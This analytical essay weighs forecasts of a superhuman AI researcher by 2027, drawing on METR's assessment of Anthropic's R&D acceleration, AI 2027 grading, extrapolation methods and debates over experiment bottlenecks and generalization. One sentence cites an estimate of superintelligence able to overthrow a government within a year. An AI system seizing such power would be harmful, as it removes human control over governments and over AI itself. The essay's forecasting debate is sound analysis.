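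Less than three months later, all the authors expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029. Lifland changed his forecast more, since in August he hadn't expected even the automated coder, an easier milestone, until 2030.

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and this team deserves credit for moving its dates later as well as earlier. But a method whose answer can move by two years in three months isn't precise enough to date the event to a particular year.

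### How AI 2027 has scored

An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, judged at the end of September 2025 that events were about a month behind the scenario. The predictions it checked ran only to August, five months after publication, so events had taken about six months to cover five months of predictions, or about 83% of the scenario's pace. The team's own grading of the 2025 predictions was a little harsher, and in April 2026 the team still put the pace at about 65%. In August 2026 it raised this to between 70% and 90%.

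These overall percentages combine very different measures. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts pointed out that in the 65% grading, AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Benchmark scores and data-center construction had raised the average. A reply in the same discussion noted that revenue, which the team had graded at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded the predicted level.

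In November, Lifland and colleagues reversed their low grade for research, concluding that AI was now speeding it up as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The speedup may have grown very quickly during 2026. But the low grade was the team's own estimate, while the high one came from a METR investigation inside Anthropic, so some of the reversal could be due to the change in how the speedup was measured.

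### METR's estimate

METR published the result on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those with answers that somebody can grade, whereas AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier.

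The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the figures:

| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
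| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that METR's data on public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no lasting change in pace. The newer, unreleased models in the data make that reading much harder to defend.

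METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for "perhaps" 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. There is no consensus on this within Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas.

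Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and, as Cotra notes, METR's reasons for crediting most of the speed-up to AI. The public evidence supports some acceleration, but its size is uncertain, and readers have to trust METR's judgment for the 80% figure.

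There are some reasons for trust. METR took no payment, kept control of its conclusions and openly criticized the effect of the redactions. Anthropic's public estimate is also consistent with METR's calculation. In August the company put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

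But acceleration can happen without automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Another such technique could raise the pace again, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the cause was the technique or automated research.

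### From twice the pace to 2027

Lifland and colleagues turned METR's estimate into a date in three steps. First, they took the overall pace as 2 and AI's share as 80%. Second, they put AI's own contribution at a factor of 1.7. This is consistent with a calculation in which AI contributes 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15, which multiply to 2. (Taking 80% of the extra progress would give 1.8, so the choice of method makes little difference.) Third, they extended several trends to estimate when AI could replace human researchers.

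A constant 1.7-fold speedup matters but would not bring distant dates close. Work that would have taken five years at the old pace would take 5 ÷ 1.7, or 2.9 years. With the same 80% share, it would take 4.1 years using METR's low figure of 1.3 and 2.3 years using the high figure of 3. At a pace of 1.7, the period from mid-November 2026 to the end of 2027 would fit 23 months of work at the old pace. For a forecast of 2027 to be right, therefore, either less than two years of such work must remain in mid-November 2026 or the pace must keep rising. If the pace started at 1.7 and doubled every year, the five years of work would take 1.6 years.

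The extrapolations suggest that both may be true:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much research speed-up each point on the capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
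| Extend the speed-up that staff report for their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the team's full model, keeping only cases with a factor of 1.7 now | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it lets automation speed up further automation. When the team also required a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. Patel cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research work as of August, up from under 1% in February.

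The rough agreement among the five methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because they rely heavily on data from one company and several depend on METR's estimate. An error in that estimate would move those methods' dates together.

The estimate had also surprised almost everyone. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Either the model was wrong or the estimate is too high. Suppose METR would report such a figure 80% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who started at 4% should then move only to 25%. The 10% is invented, and a person who trusts METR more would choose a lower number and get a higher probability. The full model keeps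 only cases with a factor of 1.7, so it shows what follows if METR is right.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the forecasters are moving in the right direction but some are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year if nobody slows down (Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

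### Do experiments limit the speed-up?

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Even if AI made every researcher ten times faster, they might spend most of the time waiting for experiments to finish. Cotra uses this limit to work out how much AI must be helping researchers if METR's estimate is right:

1. Anthropic's progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Training compute did not speed up, so better methods have to supply all the extra progress. If each used to supply half, doubling the total means that methods improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
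2. Finding better methods takes labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing for experiments stays on its old trend, labor has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labor. Cotra's rough figure for the present is ten times.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff similarly estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treats these answers as very loose evidence.

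The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed this reasoning and then changed his mind. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that such a large gain is implausible. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speedup of about 1.3 times for researchers and only about 1.1 times for overall progress.

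The OpenAI figures come from a different company, but they are a useful check because people may judge a concrete trade more accurately than a multiple. They probably understate AI's total contribution, because the researchers were comparing new AI with older AI rather than with no AI.

To explain the rest, Tadepalli suggests that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not this. His suspicion is reasonable, because a company whose researchers become more productive should want to run more experiments. But even doubling this computing power relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by only 1.24 times, according to a model of Greenblatt's that he uses. If the true total is 2, a factor of 1.6 is still unexplained.

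AI that speeds up research can keep improving without more chips, while a company can't keep increasing its spending on experiments faster than its income grows. Better researchers may also need fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ones and learn more from each. Nobody outside the AI companies has published a measurement of how far this can go.

Diminishing returns raise the same difficulty over a longer period. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Erdil accepts that AI is helping with research, but doubts that the feedback loop will run through many orders of magnitude before it stops. He gives a software-only singularity a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years. A year of faster progress doesn't show whether the returns to research, which Chan and colleagues call *r*, will stay above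 1 once machines do all the work.

Tadepalli also argues that if in-house AI already determined which company was ahead, the leaders should be pulling away. Instead, Google DeepMind's public models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He concedes that a gap may remain between the companies' unreleased models.

### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli thinks the real dispute is over the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches top experts in other fields, and notes that METR's findings are irrelevant to that step. People who predict late dates often argue that AI needs data from other kinds of work, such as managing a team or treating a patient, and that faster research alone can't produce these data.

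Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that better learning methods tend to work everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at writing and making images too. He expects automated research to compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year, which would improve AI at nearly everything, as the original progress did.

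He also disputes that new data must come from specialists. In a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, he compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the improvement than design did, but the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. AI researchers can do both without expertise in other fields. The study is good evidence about the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but it is less convincing for work whose success takes months to judge and whose methods hardly anyone writes down.

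Slow adoption would delay economic change more than it would delay AI capability. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten discussed a forecast that gives a 25% chance by 2027 of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In the forecast's central scenario, AI is doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that, so most office workers could still be employed into the 2030s even if AGI arrived very early.

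An AI company can use AI to automate its own research without waiting for other employers to adopt it. Patel reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Slow adoption elsewhere could still delay the research, because AI companies need paying customers to finance their chips.
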